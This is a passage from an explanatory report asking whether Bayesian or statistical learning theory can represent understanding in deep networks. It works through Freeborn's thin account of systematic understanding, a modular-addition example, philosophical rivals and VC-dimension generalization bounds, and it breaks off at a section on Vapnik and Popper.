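# Whether Bayesian or statistical learning theory can represent understanding in deep networks

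## What a network learns, and what the question asks

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, from a few hundred in a classroom demonstration to billions in a commercial language model. A training procedure sets their values from examples. Two bodies of theory describe the trained network. Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which a low error rate on the training examples guarantees a low error rate on new ones. Bayesian probability treats learning as the revision of degrees of belief in rival hypotheses as data arrive. Scientists also use both to describe their own reasoning from data.

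Neither Bayesian nor statistical learning theory has "understanding" among its basic terms, yet much of the argument about networks is over whether one that answers correctly has learned something about its subject or has only fitted a very flexible curve to the examples. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn (2026) thinks the two sides are largely arguing about different things because they lack a shared definition, and he proposes a deliberately minimal one. A learner has systematic understanding of a property when it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities and derives its predictions from that model, without relying on luck or stored examples. This definition does not require consciousness. The question is then whether either theory can express the difference between understanding a domain in this sense and merely fitting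 its data.

### Networks and training

A network takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. For example, a network that classifies 28-by-28-pixel photographs as cat or not cat takes in 784 brightness values and returns a score for each label. A network computes its output through a series of layers, and a network with many layers is called deep. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. The most common function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights and constants together are called the parameters.

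Training starts from random parameters and a set of inputs paired with the right outputs. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. The training procedure, gradient descent, uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to all the parameters would reduce the loss fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats, often many thousands of times. The basic procedure makes no reference to rules or concepts. Freeborn points out in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that a patchwork of separate local fits that labels every training example correctly scores just as well on the training objective as a single rule that does the same. Practitioners often add a penalty on large parameters, which changes this somewhat.

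Researchers hold some pairs back from training and test the network on them to find out whether it has learned anything beyond its examples. Training error is the share of mistakes on the training pairs. True risk is the expected share of mistakes on new cases from the same source, which researchers estimate from the error on the held-back pairs. Generalization means accurate prediction on cases outside the training data.

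Memorization is harder to define, and Freeborn notes that working definitions vary. Here it means success that depends on storing particular training examples, so that storage grows with the amount of data. Because memorization concerns how a network arrives at right answers, while generalization concerns which answers are right, the two are not strict opposites, and one network can do both. For example, language models reproduce some passages of their training text word for word and also handle a great deal of text that was not in their training data.

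For any input, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. An internal representation is the organized pattern of activations through which the network turns inputs into outputs. Freeborn writes this as *f* = *g* ∘ *r*, where *r* maps the input to an internal pattern and *g* computes the output from that pattern. Two photographs of the same cat may differ in nearly every pixel and still produce nearly the same pattern. He thinks the structure that supports generalization usually lies in how *r* arranges the inputs, and seldom in the raw inputs themselves.

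### Addition modulo 113

Arithmetic on a clock face is a much cleaner test case than recognizing cats in photographs, where nobody can write down the rule for what counts as a cat. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 5 = 3, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. Addition modulo 113 works the same way with 113 in place of 12, so 110 + 5 = 115 becomes 2. The inputs run from 0 to 112, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, each with exactly one right answer.

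Freeborn trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a random 60 percent of these pairs, or about 7,661, leaving about 5,108 for testing. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol with no indication of its size. It gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score counts as its answer. The set-up follows *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which used the same modulus but trained on only 30 percent of the pairs. Other research, including *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), still uses that smaller split.

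The task is useful because similarity between examples helps little in solving it. A network that has seen many cats can often classify a new photograph correctly by treating it like similar ones in its training set. When adding on a clock face, (10, 5) and (1, 2) both give 3, but nothing about the symbols suggests that they belong together.

A learner that only stores the 7,661 training pairs and their answers in a lookup table has zero training error. It has no entry for the other 5,108 pairs, so its default output for them will be right about once in 113 tries. Each empty cell can be filled in 113 ways, so 113 to the power 5,108 complete tables fit the training data, a number with more than ten thousand digits, and exactly one of those tables is addition modulo 113.

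The same count applies to any classification task. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, observe that with *C* possible labels and *T* test cases, *C* to the power *T* functions fit the training set perfectly, and the overwhelming majority of them predict badly. They also tested a learner that picked at random among the functions that fitted its training data. The inputs were the 128 strings of seven binary digits, with half used for training, and the learner did no better than chance on the other half. The training data alone therefore cannot explain why a network generalizes. The learner must also have an inductive bias, which makes it favour some functions over others that fit equally well.

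A learner with a very strong bias might consider only rules of the form *a* + *b* + *k* modulo 113, where *k* is a fixed but unknown number from 0 to 112. Ordinary modular addition is the case *k* = 0. This learner has only 113 functions to choose from, so a single training pair determines *k*. If the answer for (110, 5) is 2, then *k* is 0. If the answer is 9, then *k* is 7. Either way, the answers to all the other 12,768 pairs follow, and the remaining training pairs serve only as checks. In the lookup table, the entry for (110, 5) has no bearing on any other entry.

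This rule family is a tool for comparison. Nobody found it inside a network, and a learner restricted to it starts with most of the problem's structure. Freeborn raises a similar worry about one of his own demonstrations, a model of the orbit of Mars that could only ever return an ellipse. It recovered a good value for how elongated the orbit is, but he grants that one may ask how much of this result is due to the learned numbers and how much to the structure built around them.

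### Function, distribution and mechanism

If the lookup table had all 12,769 correct entries, it would give the same answer as the rule *a* + *b* modulo 113 on every possible input. Whether a theory treats the completed table and the rule as different depends on which of three things the theory describes.

One level is the input-output function, which assigns an answer to every input. Here, a complete table of answers and a rule that produces those answers are the same object. Training error and true risk also belong at this level, because they depend only on which answers are right and how often each case comes up.

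A theory may instead describe a probability distribution over functions. A network with fixed parameters computes exactly one function, as Mingard and colleagues stress, but training starts from random parameters, so before training each function has some chance of being the one that the network computes. They define the prior probability of a function *f* as that chance:

*P*(*f*) = the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes *f*.

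Many parameter settings can compute the same *f*, and *P*(*f*) is their total probability. Conditioning on the training data removes every function that gets a training pair wrong and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In the arithmetic example, suppose the lookup table starts with a distribution that treats every cell as an independent, evenly weighted guess. After 7,661 training pairs, the probability is still spread evenly over all 113 to the power 5,108 ways of filling the remaining cells. If the rule family starts with probability 1/113 on each value of *k*, one pair is enough to put all the probability on a single function.

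The probabilities a network produces can be confused with a distribution over functions. Software can convert the 113 scores for a given pair into 113 probabilities that sum to one, but these are part of the output for that pair and so belong to the input-output function. A distribution over functions describes a learner's built-in bias toward some functions before it receives data, the spread of results over many training runs, or an observer's beliefs about which function is correct.

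The remaining candidate is the mechanism, the steps by which the system gets from input to output. Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* illustrates this with two programs that compute the factorial of 7. One keeps a running product, while the other sets up a chain of unfinished multiplications and works back through it once it reaches the end. Both programs always give the same result, but they use different operations to reach it. In the arithmetic case, one mechanism is looking up a row in a completed table. Nanda and colleagues found a quite different one in their trained network, which turns each number into a rotation of a circle and combines the rotations.

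A mechanism determines the function it computes, but different mechanisms can compute the same function. A distribution over functions therefore carries no information about mechanism, at least on its own, because adding up all the parameter settings that compute *f* discards any differences among them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) remarks that machine learning has a mature theory of how well a model predicts but no comparable account of when an experiment determines how the model computes, and it offers the beginnings of one.

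The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical realization of that algorithm. His division overlaps with the one made in this section but does not match it exactly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models and places Bayesian models at the level of the problem and its ideal solution. People usually apply Bayesian models at that level, but the mathematics does not require it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the general point that choosing a formalism does not by itself commit anyone to a level of analysis. Someone could assign probabilities to mechanisms as well as to functions, so it always matters what the probabilities are about.

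### What would count as representing understanding

Two related questions are worded almost identically. One is whether people understand networks. Ku and colleagues write that computer scientists "have created systems that they do not understand", and researchers are trying to remedy this by examining the internal parts of trained networks. The other is whether networks help people understand the world. Sullivan argues that an opaque model can help scientists understand a phenomenon, provided there is good evidence connecting the model to it. She calls weak evidence for this connection "link uncertainty" and argues that it harms understanding more than opacity does.

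Whether a network understands something is a separate question from whether people understand the network or learn about its subject from it. The modular addition network, for example, could have computed its answers by a general rule before anyone looked inside. When Nanda and colleagues did look inside, people came to understand the network but learned nothing new about addition.

In this report, a framework represents understanding if it distinguishes a learner that understands a domain in Freeborn's sense from one that merely fits the data. It must describe the two differently in its own terms, without anyone having labelled them beforehand. Freeborn's notion comes in degrees, so the framework should also distinguish a learner that understands more from one that understands less. This criterion is a reading of the question and does not come from Freeborn or either theory.

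The restriction to a framework's own terms matters because either theory can be used to express conclusions reached by other methods. Statistical learning theory's own terms are error rates, sample sizes and measures of how flexible a set of functions is. Those of Bayesian probability are priors, likelihoods and posteriors. Suppose a researcher examines a network's internal workings, concludes that it uses a rule, and then assigns high probability to the hypothesis "this network uses a rule". The probability is legitimate, but the researcher had already distinguished the rule from a patchwork before using the probability calculus.

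The ban on labels also rules out distinguishing two networks merely by listing their parameters. Any two networks have different parameters, so the lists always differ, but they don't show which network understands. A prior has the same defect if an analyst has tuned it to favour the learner already known to understand.

On this criterion, the first comparison is easy. The partial lookup table is wrong on about 99 percent of the held-back pairs and the rule is wrong on none, so any theory that includes true risk can distinguish them. The completed table and the rule both have a true risk of zero, and a theory limited to input-output functions cannot distinguish them. The completed table is artificial, since nobody could fill in 5,108 missing answers correctly by storage alone, and in this domain a perfect score on the held-back pairs all but rules out pure memorization. But learners that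 all generalize well may do so through different internal structures, and those cases are harder for both theories.

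## A thin account of systematic understanding

Whether two learners that predict equally well can differ in understanding depends on what understanding requires beyond good predictions. Freeborn answers this in an April 2026 preprint. He calls his account thin because it leaves out the feeling of insight and, in its basic form, causal mechanisms. He does not claim to capture everything people mean by "understanding", but he hopes readers who prefer a richer notion can still use his to identify where they disagree.

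### The four conditions

Freeborn treats understanding as a relation between an agent and one property of a target system, so a network may understand one property of its subject and not another. An agent system *S* systematically understands a property *p* of a target system *T* to the extent that:

- *S* contains a part *M* that works as an adequate model of some aspect of *T*;
- *M* systematically tracks *p* without memorizing it;
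- bridge principles connect the terms of *M* to those of *T*;
- *S* can use *M* to derive *p*, at least approximately.

"Adequate" means good enough for the agent's purpose. A model can be adequate even if it idealizes its target or misrepresents parts of it, as long as its predictions of *p* are accurate enough and are accurate because the model tracks something real.

Bridge principles are the fixed rules that tie the network's numbers to the target. In the modular addition experiment, they are the assignment of symbols to numbers and the rule for reading an answer off the scores. Without these rules, the network only turns lists of numbers into other lists. Freeborn assumes that physical systems can have internal states that are about something in the world, but does not try to settle what makes them so. He mentions several theories that would allow such states, including the view that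 a state is about whatever it reliably carries information about.

The derivation condition requires the system itself to produce the predictions by a fixed procedure. Researchers often train a smaller model, called a probe, to read information out of a network's activations. A successful probe is evidence that the information is present, but reading it out this way does not count as the network's own derivation, because the network never runs the probe.

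### Why the whole pipeline is assessed

A network's raw inputs and outputs are uninterpreted numbers, so Freeborn assesses the whole deployed pipeline:

situation in the target → input → internal pattern → scores → interpreted answer

The two middle arrows are the maps *r* and *g* from the previous section, which together make up the trained network. The outer arrows are the encoding and decoding rules. Freeborn counts these rules as part of the agent only if engineers fix them at deployment, the system runs them automatically, and they contribute to its ability to get from situations to answers. Otherwise an assessor could wait for an output, invent a translation that makes it correct, and credit the system with understanding.

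The agent can therefore include more than its most obvious part. In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. A common reply is that the man and the room together understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. Freeborn's definition allows for this reply.

We must also specify the target, which is difficult when the system is a language model. Freeborn separates whether a language model understands human language from whether it understands the world that language describes. The two questions have different targets and need different bridge principles and evidence. He leaves both for later research and works with geometry, arithmetic, orbits and a board game, where the target is clearer.

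### Robustness and compression

Freeborn offers a test for whether a system is merely memorizing. Take a family Π of changes to the target situation, chosen so that they alter features irrelevant to *p* and leave alone whatever determines *p*. A system that does not memorize should satisfy, at least to some degree,

*p̂*(*S*, *ω*) ≈ *p̂*(*S*, *π*(*ω*)) for every situation *ω* in the intended domain and every change *π* in Π,

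where *p̂*(*S*, *ω*) is the system's prediction of *p* in situation *ω*. In addition modulo 113, one such change adds 1 to the first number and subtracts 1 from the second. This turns (110, 5) into (111, 4), and the answer is 2 for both. A lookup table that happens to store the first pair and not the second will usually fail. A network that computes the sum will pass.

A program that answers 2 to every question also passes, because its prediction never changes, though it is right on only 113 of the 12,769 pairs. Freeborn explains that predictions should stay approximately correct, which would exclude this program, but his formula requires only that they stay approximately the same. He presents the formula as a necessary condition for non-memorization, and this program shows that it is not sufficient for understanding. The program fails on adequacy because it does not predict *p* accurately.

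Freeborn adds a compression proxy to the robustness test. With the bridge principles held fixed, the description length of a system's strategy (the number of bits needed to state it) should not grow in proportion to the number of training examples. A lookup table needs a new entry for each new example, while the rule for modular addition stays the same length. The constant program also passes, as it should, because it has memorized nothing.

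The proxy is needed because the completed lookup table described earlier passes the robustness test and predicts perfectly. The table takes about 87,000 bits to write down, at just under seven bits per entry, whereas the rule fits on one line. Apart from artificial exceptions like this table, Freeborn expects robustness and compression to go together in practice, because a system that stores every detail of its training sample should break when the details change.

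Compression does not guarantee understanding either. An image classifier can compress its training data by relying on backgrounds that happen to go with certain labels. Freeborn says that such a classifier compresses the wrong thing, and a robustness test that varies the backgrounds would expose this.

Freeborn's account borrows from the frameworks examined here. He defines memorization with the minimum description length framework, which prefers hypotheses that allow a shorter statement of the data, and he lists an idealized Bayesian learner among the agents that might understand. This gives the compression view an advantage, but its fit with his definition of memorization is guaranteed and so counts for little. The harder question is whether it can also express tracking, bridge principles and derivation. Bayesian probability gains less from his account, because even if an ideal Bayesian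 learner can understand a domain, the probability calculus may not be able to identify which learners do.

### From Brahe to Gauss

Understanding comes in degrees on this account. It increases as a system compresses more of the target's stable structure and as its predictions hold up under a wider family of changes. Freeborn gives no rule for comparing a system that does better on compression with one that does better on robustness, so his two measures rank only some pairs of systems.

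Freeborn illustrates the idea with planetary orbits. Tycho Brahe had accurate records of the positions of Mars and Venus, and could predict them over short periods by estimating between and just beyond his observations. Freeborn grants Brahe some understanding, though very little. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from a geometrical model in which each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Kepler had to accept the elliptical shape as a basic fact, but Isaac Newton showed that it follows from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss explained why it is the square. If a field spreads evenly from a point in three-dimensional space, at distance *r* it covers a sphere of area 4π*r*², so its strength falls as 1/*r*².

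Prediction improves from Brahe to Kepler, and again from Kepler to Newton, whose theory covers far more than planets. But Gauss's field and Newton's force law give the same orbits, so a measure of accuracy on orbits cannot rank Gauss higher. Gauss derives the inverse-square law, which Newton had to assume. The same reasoning shows that in a space with four dimensions the force would fall with the cube of the distance, a case Newton's law leaves open. Freeborn's ranking of Gauss above Newton therefore depends on how their models are organized, which is also what separates the completed lookup table from the rule.

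### The torus experiment

Freeborn's simplest experiment asks whether a network can pick up a global property from purely local information. The target is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which he describes by assigning a number to every point in space:

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (2 − √(*x*² + *y*²))² + *z*² − 0.7²

*F* is zero on the surface of the torus, negative inside it and positive outside it. A network with 4,481 parameters takes the three coordinates of a point and returns an estimate of *F*. Freeborn trained it on 262,144 points in a 64 × 64 × 64 grid that fills a cube around the torus. Each training example consists of a single point and its value of *F*, with no label for the hole.

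Freeborn then used a standard algorithm called marching cubes, which goes through space cell by cell and places triangles wherever the network's output crosses zero. The triangles formed one closed surface. The number of holes in such a surface, its genus, is (2 − *χ*)/2, where *χ* is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. Here *χ* was 0 and the genus was 1, so the learned surface has one hole, like the real torus. He concludes that the network understands this property, although it has no explicit concept of a hole.

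The correct genus is weaker evidence than it looks. Marching cubes works on any grid of values, so running it directly on the 262,144 training values, without a network, would also produce a surface with one hole. A network that had only memorized those values would therefore have passed too. The network's size is better evidence that it did something other than memorize, because it has only about one parameter for every 58 training values, which leaves little room to store them individually.

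The experiment also has only one target, so the right answer never varies. A program that always prints "1" would state the genus correctly, pass the robustness test and take up almost no space. It falls short only in that its answer does not come from an internal model of the surface. Repeating the experiment on surfaces with no hole or two holes would show whether the answer changes with the target.

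Freeborn is inconsistent about whether the agent or the human investigator counts the holes. His main text and one footnote include marching cubes and the genus calculation in the agent, while another footnote describes marching cubes as the investigator's tool. The difference matters under his derivation condition. If the investigator counts the holes, the network produces only claims about *F* at single points and derives nothing about holes. If the agent counts them, it derives the genus with a hand-written routine that already contains the definition of genus. For such cases he has a stronger requirement, that the added routines and the learned part form a single competence that could not be more fairly credited to an outside user, but he does not apply it to the torus.

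### Varieties of understanding and the ideal of science

The torus network has what Freeborn calls structural understanding, which requires a mapping between the model and the target that preserves the relations relevant to *p* but may ignore others. His example is a student with a sample of barium-137m, a radioactive isotope. The student writes d*N*/d*t* = −*λN*, where *N* is the expected number of undecayed nuclei and *λ* is a measured constant. Real nuclei decay at random, one at a time, so the equation's smooth curve is an idealization. It still preserves the relevant relation, that the rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei left.

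Reductive understanding requires the agent to derive the property from a more fundamental theory, as Newton did with Kepler's ellipses. The student would move toward it by deriving the decay equation from the structure of the nucleus. Freeborn leaves open whether reductive understanding is strictly more demanding than structural understanding.

Causal understanding requires the model to predict what happens when someone intervenes. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. In the usual notation, *P*(*p* | *X* = *x*) is the probability of *p* when someone observes that *X* has the value *x*, and *P*(*p* | do(*X* = *x*)) is its probability when someone sets *X* to *x*. A model with causal understanding must get the second probability right. Freeborn mentions causal understanding as a promising extension but does not develop it.

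Scientists and philosophers have often favoured what Freeborn calls the ideal of scientific understanding. A model that meets it is reductive, unifying (it covers many cases with a few reusable principles) and symbolic, so that people can write it down, criticize it and build on it. Freeborn doubts that most human understanding is like this. A physicist does not solve Newton's equations to catch a ball. A honeybee colony combines the directions and distances that returning foragers signal by dancing, although no single bee does trigonometry. He counts both abilities as real understanding.

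### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Freeborn's main claim about deep learning is that trained networks often have real systematic understanding, but that it usually falls short of the scientific ideal in predictable ways. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis and describes five forms of fracture. A network's internal coordinates may not match the variables that make the subject simple. It may use many local mappings instead of a few general principles. Freeborn labels this "non-reducibility", though his description better fits a lack of unification. A small change to the input may switch the network from one local mapping to another and abruptly change its behaviour. The network may depend on a regularity that holds only in the training data. Finally, it may mix factors that a reusable model would keep separate.

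Freeborn expects this pattern because flexible networks can fit data with a patchwork, gradient descent tends to find patchworks early, and the training objective puts little pressure on networks to replace one that works. He adds that something has to counteract this tendency before a network becomes unified. In the modular addition experiment, a penalty on large parameters favored simpler solutions, and the domain had a simple rule to find. Engineers can also build a symmetry or a conservation law into a network's design, which leaves less room for patchwork. By contrast, research by Nikankin and colleagues (2025), which Freeborn cites, found a "bag of heuristics" in large language models doing ordinary arithmetic, including neurons that respond when a number falls within a certain range.

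The hypothesis is about what usually happens, but the support for it is a few small demonstrations and other researchers' case studies, with no count across many networks. Freeborn allows exceptions, so a single unified network would not refute the hypothesis. His explanation of the pattern is easier to test, because it predicts that networks will tend to stay fragmented when training applies no pressure toward simplicity or the domain has no simple regularity.

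### Richer accounts of understanding

Philosophers of science often require more for understanding than Freeborn does. According to Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation*, a person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on. The dependence need not be causal. For example, Xanthippe became a widow because her husband Socrates died, but his death did not cause this in the ordinary way. A good dependency model also records what the phenomenon does not depend on. Greater accuracy and comprehensiveness both increase understanding, and it can be worth giving up some of one for more of the other.

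Dellsén's account helps explain why the constant program passes Freeborn's robustness test. The test checks whether a system's predictions stay the same when factors that *p* does not depend on change. A program that always answers 2 gives the same prediction whatever changes, so it gets every independence right while missing everything that *p* does depend on.

The two accounts can differ on a network that predicts storms from barometer readings. The readings track the weather, so a model built on them might satisfy Freeborn's conditions for structural understanding. Dellsén would credit it with little understanding, because storms do not depend on barometers. Freeborn could reply that the causal variety of understanding handles this case, but then the basic account does not separate correlation from dependence, a difference that matters for many scientific purposes. Dellsén also takes understanding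 to occur in minds and uses "grasp" as a placeholder for the relation between a mind and its model. Freeborn replaces grasping with derivation, which one can check in a machine.

Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, think Dellsén's account is too weak for science. Their example is the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how populations of predators and prey change over time. A diagram showing that each population's growth depends on the other can be completely accurate and include every relevant factor, but it still omits the cycle in which a rise in prey leads to a rise in predators. They also argue that experts know the limits of their models. A scientist who treats a basketball as a point without spin knows that this works for estimating rough shooting angles but not for giving advice about spin. They would therefore add two measures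 of quality: closeness to established scientific models and information about where those models apply.

The objection about cycles is weaker against Freeborn, because a structure-preserving mapping can include rates and dynamics, as it does in the barium example. The proposed remedy suits networks badly. If understanding increases with closeness to established scientific models, a network that found a correct but unfamiliar representation would score low. The point about limits is harder for Freeborn to answer. None of his four conditions requires a system to register where its model stops working, and he says that the ball-catching physicist would probably miss on the Moon but still understands something about the ball's motion. His best defence is that Linnemann and Michels want to separate scientific experts from laypeople, while he says that his conditions may not suffice for the strongest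 kinds of scientific understanding.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), sets out conditions for explanatory understanding, which is understanding why something is the case. An agent must have an explanation that is correct at least in central respects, justifiably accept it, and be able to draw inferences from it. He asks whether people gain such understanding from a network's predictions, and sets aside whether the network understands anything. He argues that a network might contain an explanation, but that scientists who have only trained and used it usually cannot tell whether it does.

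Beisbart's conditions are much stricter than Freeborn's when applied to the network itself. Freeborn requires accurate predictions and something like the ability to draw inferences. He does not require an explanation, and it is unclear what it would mean for a network to accept one or to be justified in accepting it. The gap is smaller than it seems, because Freeborn's notion concerns understanding a subject rather than understanding why something happened. Beisbart follows this common distinction and allows some understanding of a subject without any explanation.

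A sharper disagreement concerns what a network's internal values represent. Beisbart discusses a network that Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained on planetary orbits. They built Newton's second and third laws into the network, then recovered Newton's law of gravitation by fitting formulas to its internal values after training. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". He adds that the network did not recognize the values as forces, and that only human interpretation made them forces. Freeborn can reply that recognition is unnecessary if fixed bridge principles connect the values to the orbits. But by his own rules, he could not count the formula fitting as part of the network's competence, because the researchers did it after training.

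### Who decides which changes are irrelevant

The robustness test depends on the family Π, and Freeborn says that the choice of which changes preserve the relevant structure is "necessarily interest-relative". If so, whether a system understands may depend on the assessor's interests.

Part of this is harmless, because the choice of property only determines which question about understanding someone is asking. Once they have chosen it, which changes affect it is a matter of fact. The background of a photograph, for example, is irrelevant to a system that detects cats but relevant to one that detects whether a cat is indoors. Dellsén similarly allows that understanding human mating means different things to a physician, a psychologist and an ecologist.

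The size of Π is a bigger problem. A picture of a cat still shows a cat if the background changes, if the cat is photographed in thick fog, or if a child's drawing replaces the photograph. An assessor who includes only changes of lighting may conclude that a classifier understands, while one who includes drawings may conclude that it doesn't, though both have chosen changes that preserve the property. An assessor could even include no changes, and then every system would pass. Freeborn says that the bridge principles must specify Π, and elsewhere that they must be in place before deployment, which prevents an assessor from removing the failures afterwards. But Freeborn does not say how wide Π should be to begin with.

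A claim that a network understands something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the property, the intended domain and the range of changes. Once these are fixed, whether the predictions hold up is a matter of fact that different assessors can check. We can add these choices to statistical learning theory or Bayesian probability without breaking the rule against labelling the learners in advance, because the choices describe the task and leave open which learner understands it.

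## The statistical learning view: reliable prediction on new data

Once assessors have fixed the property, the domain and the range of changes, they still have to find out whether a system's predictions are right. Some philosophers and computer scientists think correct prediction is the main thing anyone can ask of a learner, whether a scientist or a machine. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the mathematical basis for this view in the late 1960s. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni applied it to the philosophy of induction in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007).

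### Reliability as the aim

Induction means reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and philosophers have long asked what could justify it. One answer appeals to reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their methods and beliefs to each other until everything fits. Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, accept that people do this but point to evidence that the results are fragile and unreliable. They propose judging an inductive method by how likely its conclusions are to be correct.

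This standard has several advantages. Researchers can estimate an error rate without knowing how the learner works, and they can apply the same measure to a physicist, a machine that reads zip codes and a language model. The standard also covers learners that have no theory of their subject but are accurate enough to sort mail. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, note that an excellent classifier of handwritten 7s and 8s "embodies no theory of the entities it is classifying" beyond the fact that they fall into classes.

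The success of deep learning has strengthened the case for the statistical learning view. In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn complained that neural networks reduced learning to statistical modelling, which they thought could never produce the systematic rules that much of human thought requires. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that deep learning has vindicated the statistical learning they dismissed. Much the same procedure of scoring a guess and correcting the error now trains systems in very different domains. Language models learn to predict missing words, image generators predict the noise added to a picture, and game-playing systems predict how promising a position is.

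Rothschild's claim is modest. He thinks the design of the networks also matters a great deal, and he points out that deep networks still do not recover Newton's laws from observations of systems that obey them. He is also defending a way of learning rather than Vapnik's theorems about when learning works. Large networks are a success for that way of learning but a serious problem for the theorems.

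### A guarantee for 113 rules

The theorems concern a fixed but unknown probability distribution over cases, each consisting of an input and its right answer. The basic assumption is that training cases and new cases are independent draws from this distribution. *R*(*h*) denotes the true risk of a function *h*, and *R̂*(*h*) denotes its training error on *n* cases.

The simplest learning method, empirical risk minimization, picks a function with the lowest training error from a class *H* of candidates. Harman and Kulkarni call this "enumerative induction" and stress that it makes sense only if *H* leaves out many functions, because otherwise the functions that fit the data will disagree about every new case.

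For a finite class, a short calculation shows how much a perfect fit is worth. Suppose that a function has a true risk above *ε*. It answers one random case correctly with probability below 1 − *ε*, and *n* independent cases correctly with probability below (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−*εn*). If *H* has |*H*| members, the chance that any such bad function gets through all *n* cases is therefore at most |*H*| e^(−*εn*). Setting this equal to a small number *δ* and solving for *ε* gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every function in *H* that makes no training errors satisfies

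*R*(*h*) ≤ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*.

In the modular addition task, *n* is 7,661. Let *δ* be 0.05, so that the guarantee holds with 95 percent probability. For the 113 rules of the form *a* + *b* + *k*, ln 113 is about 4.7 and ln 20 is about 3.0, so the true risk is at most 7.7/7,661, or about 0.1 percent. The class of all lookup tables has 113 to the power 12,769 members, and the logarithm of that number is about 60,364. The bound is then about 7.9. Since no risk can exceed 1, this says nothing. (Freeborn drew distinct pairs, so his draws were not quite independent, but this only makes it harder for a bad function to get through.)

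The bound is loose even for the rules. A single training pair is enough to find the right rule, but the bound drops below 1 only at eight pairs. For the tables, that takes about 60,000 pairs, nearly five times as many as exist. A learner that stores its training pairs and guesses the rest has an actual risk of about 40 percent, because a new random pair has a 60 percent chance of being one it has stored.

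Statistical learning theory therefore does distinguish, with good reason, between learning a rule and storing answers. For any set of 7,661 training answers, some table fits perfectly, so a table's perfect fit is no evidence about the remaining pairs. The rules can fit only 113 of the 113 to the power 7,661 possible sets of training answers, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence for one of them to fit unless it were also right, or nearly right, on the remaining pairs.

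### Capacity and uniform convergence

Learners often make some training errors, so the theory needs a more general guarantee. A class has the property of uniform convergence if, for any *ε* and *δ* above zero, there is a sample size at which, whatever the distribution,

|*R̂*(*h*) − *R*(*h*)| ≤ *ε* for every *h* in *H* at once, with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

The guarantee has to cover every function at once because the learner chooses *h* after seeing the data. If a class is large enough, some of its functions will fit the data by luck, and the learner will pick one of them.

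For the 113 rules and 7,661 pairs, a standard calculation puts the gap between training error and true risk at 2.3 percentage points or less. The learner can still do badly. If the right answers came from multiplication modulo 113, the best of the 113 rules would be right on only 225 of the 12,769 pairs. Its training error would also be about 98 percent, so the failure would be visible from the training data. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) separates two sources of error: the error of the best function in the class, which depends on whether the chosen class is suitable, and how far the learner falls short of that function, which the theorems control.

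Most classes used in practice are infinite, so counting their members does not work. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the count with a measure of capacity now called the VC dimension. A class of yes-or-no functions shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points that do not lie in a row, but they cannot shatter any set of four. If the four points form a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is therefore three.

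Capacity is different from the number of parameters. The curves sin(*αx*) have one adjustable parameter, but a suitably large *α* can fit any labels on arbitrarily many well-chosen points, so their VC dimension is infinite. The central theorem for yes-or-no questions is that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and a similar measure exists for questions with more than two answers. In practice, the size of the dimension also matters. The set of all yes-or-no tables for the 12,769 pairs has a VC dimension of 12,769, which is finite but far too large for a sample of 7,661.

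Sometimes nobody knows in advance how flexible the class of functions needs to be. Vapnik's second method, structural risk minimization, uses a series of classes of increasing capacity and picks the function with the smallest sum of training error and a penalty for the capacity of its class. In the arithmetic example, the first class could be the 113 rules and the second all the tables. Dividing the 5 percent chance of failure equally between them raises the bound for the rules only from about 0.10 to 0.11 percent. A learner that chooses a rule whenever one fits can therefore include the tables with almost no increase in the bound for the rules.

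Harman and Kulkarni value this method because its error approaches the lowest that any function could achieve as the data grow without limit. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008), in a review of *Reliable Reasoning*, object that Vapnik designed it mainly for small samples, where it bounds the risk of the function the learner has actually chosen. The small-sample guarantee is the more useful of the two for judging whether a particular network has learned something, since every network has had a finite amount of training.

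### Vapnik and Popper

A class that can fit any data resembles a theory that no evidence could refute. Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory must be refutable. He defined a theory's dimension as the largest number *d* such that no set of *d* observations could refute it.

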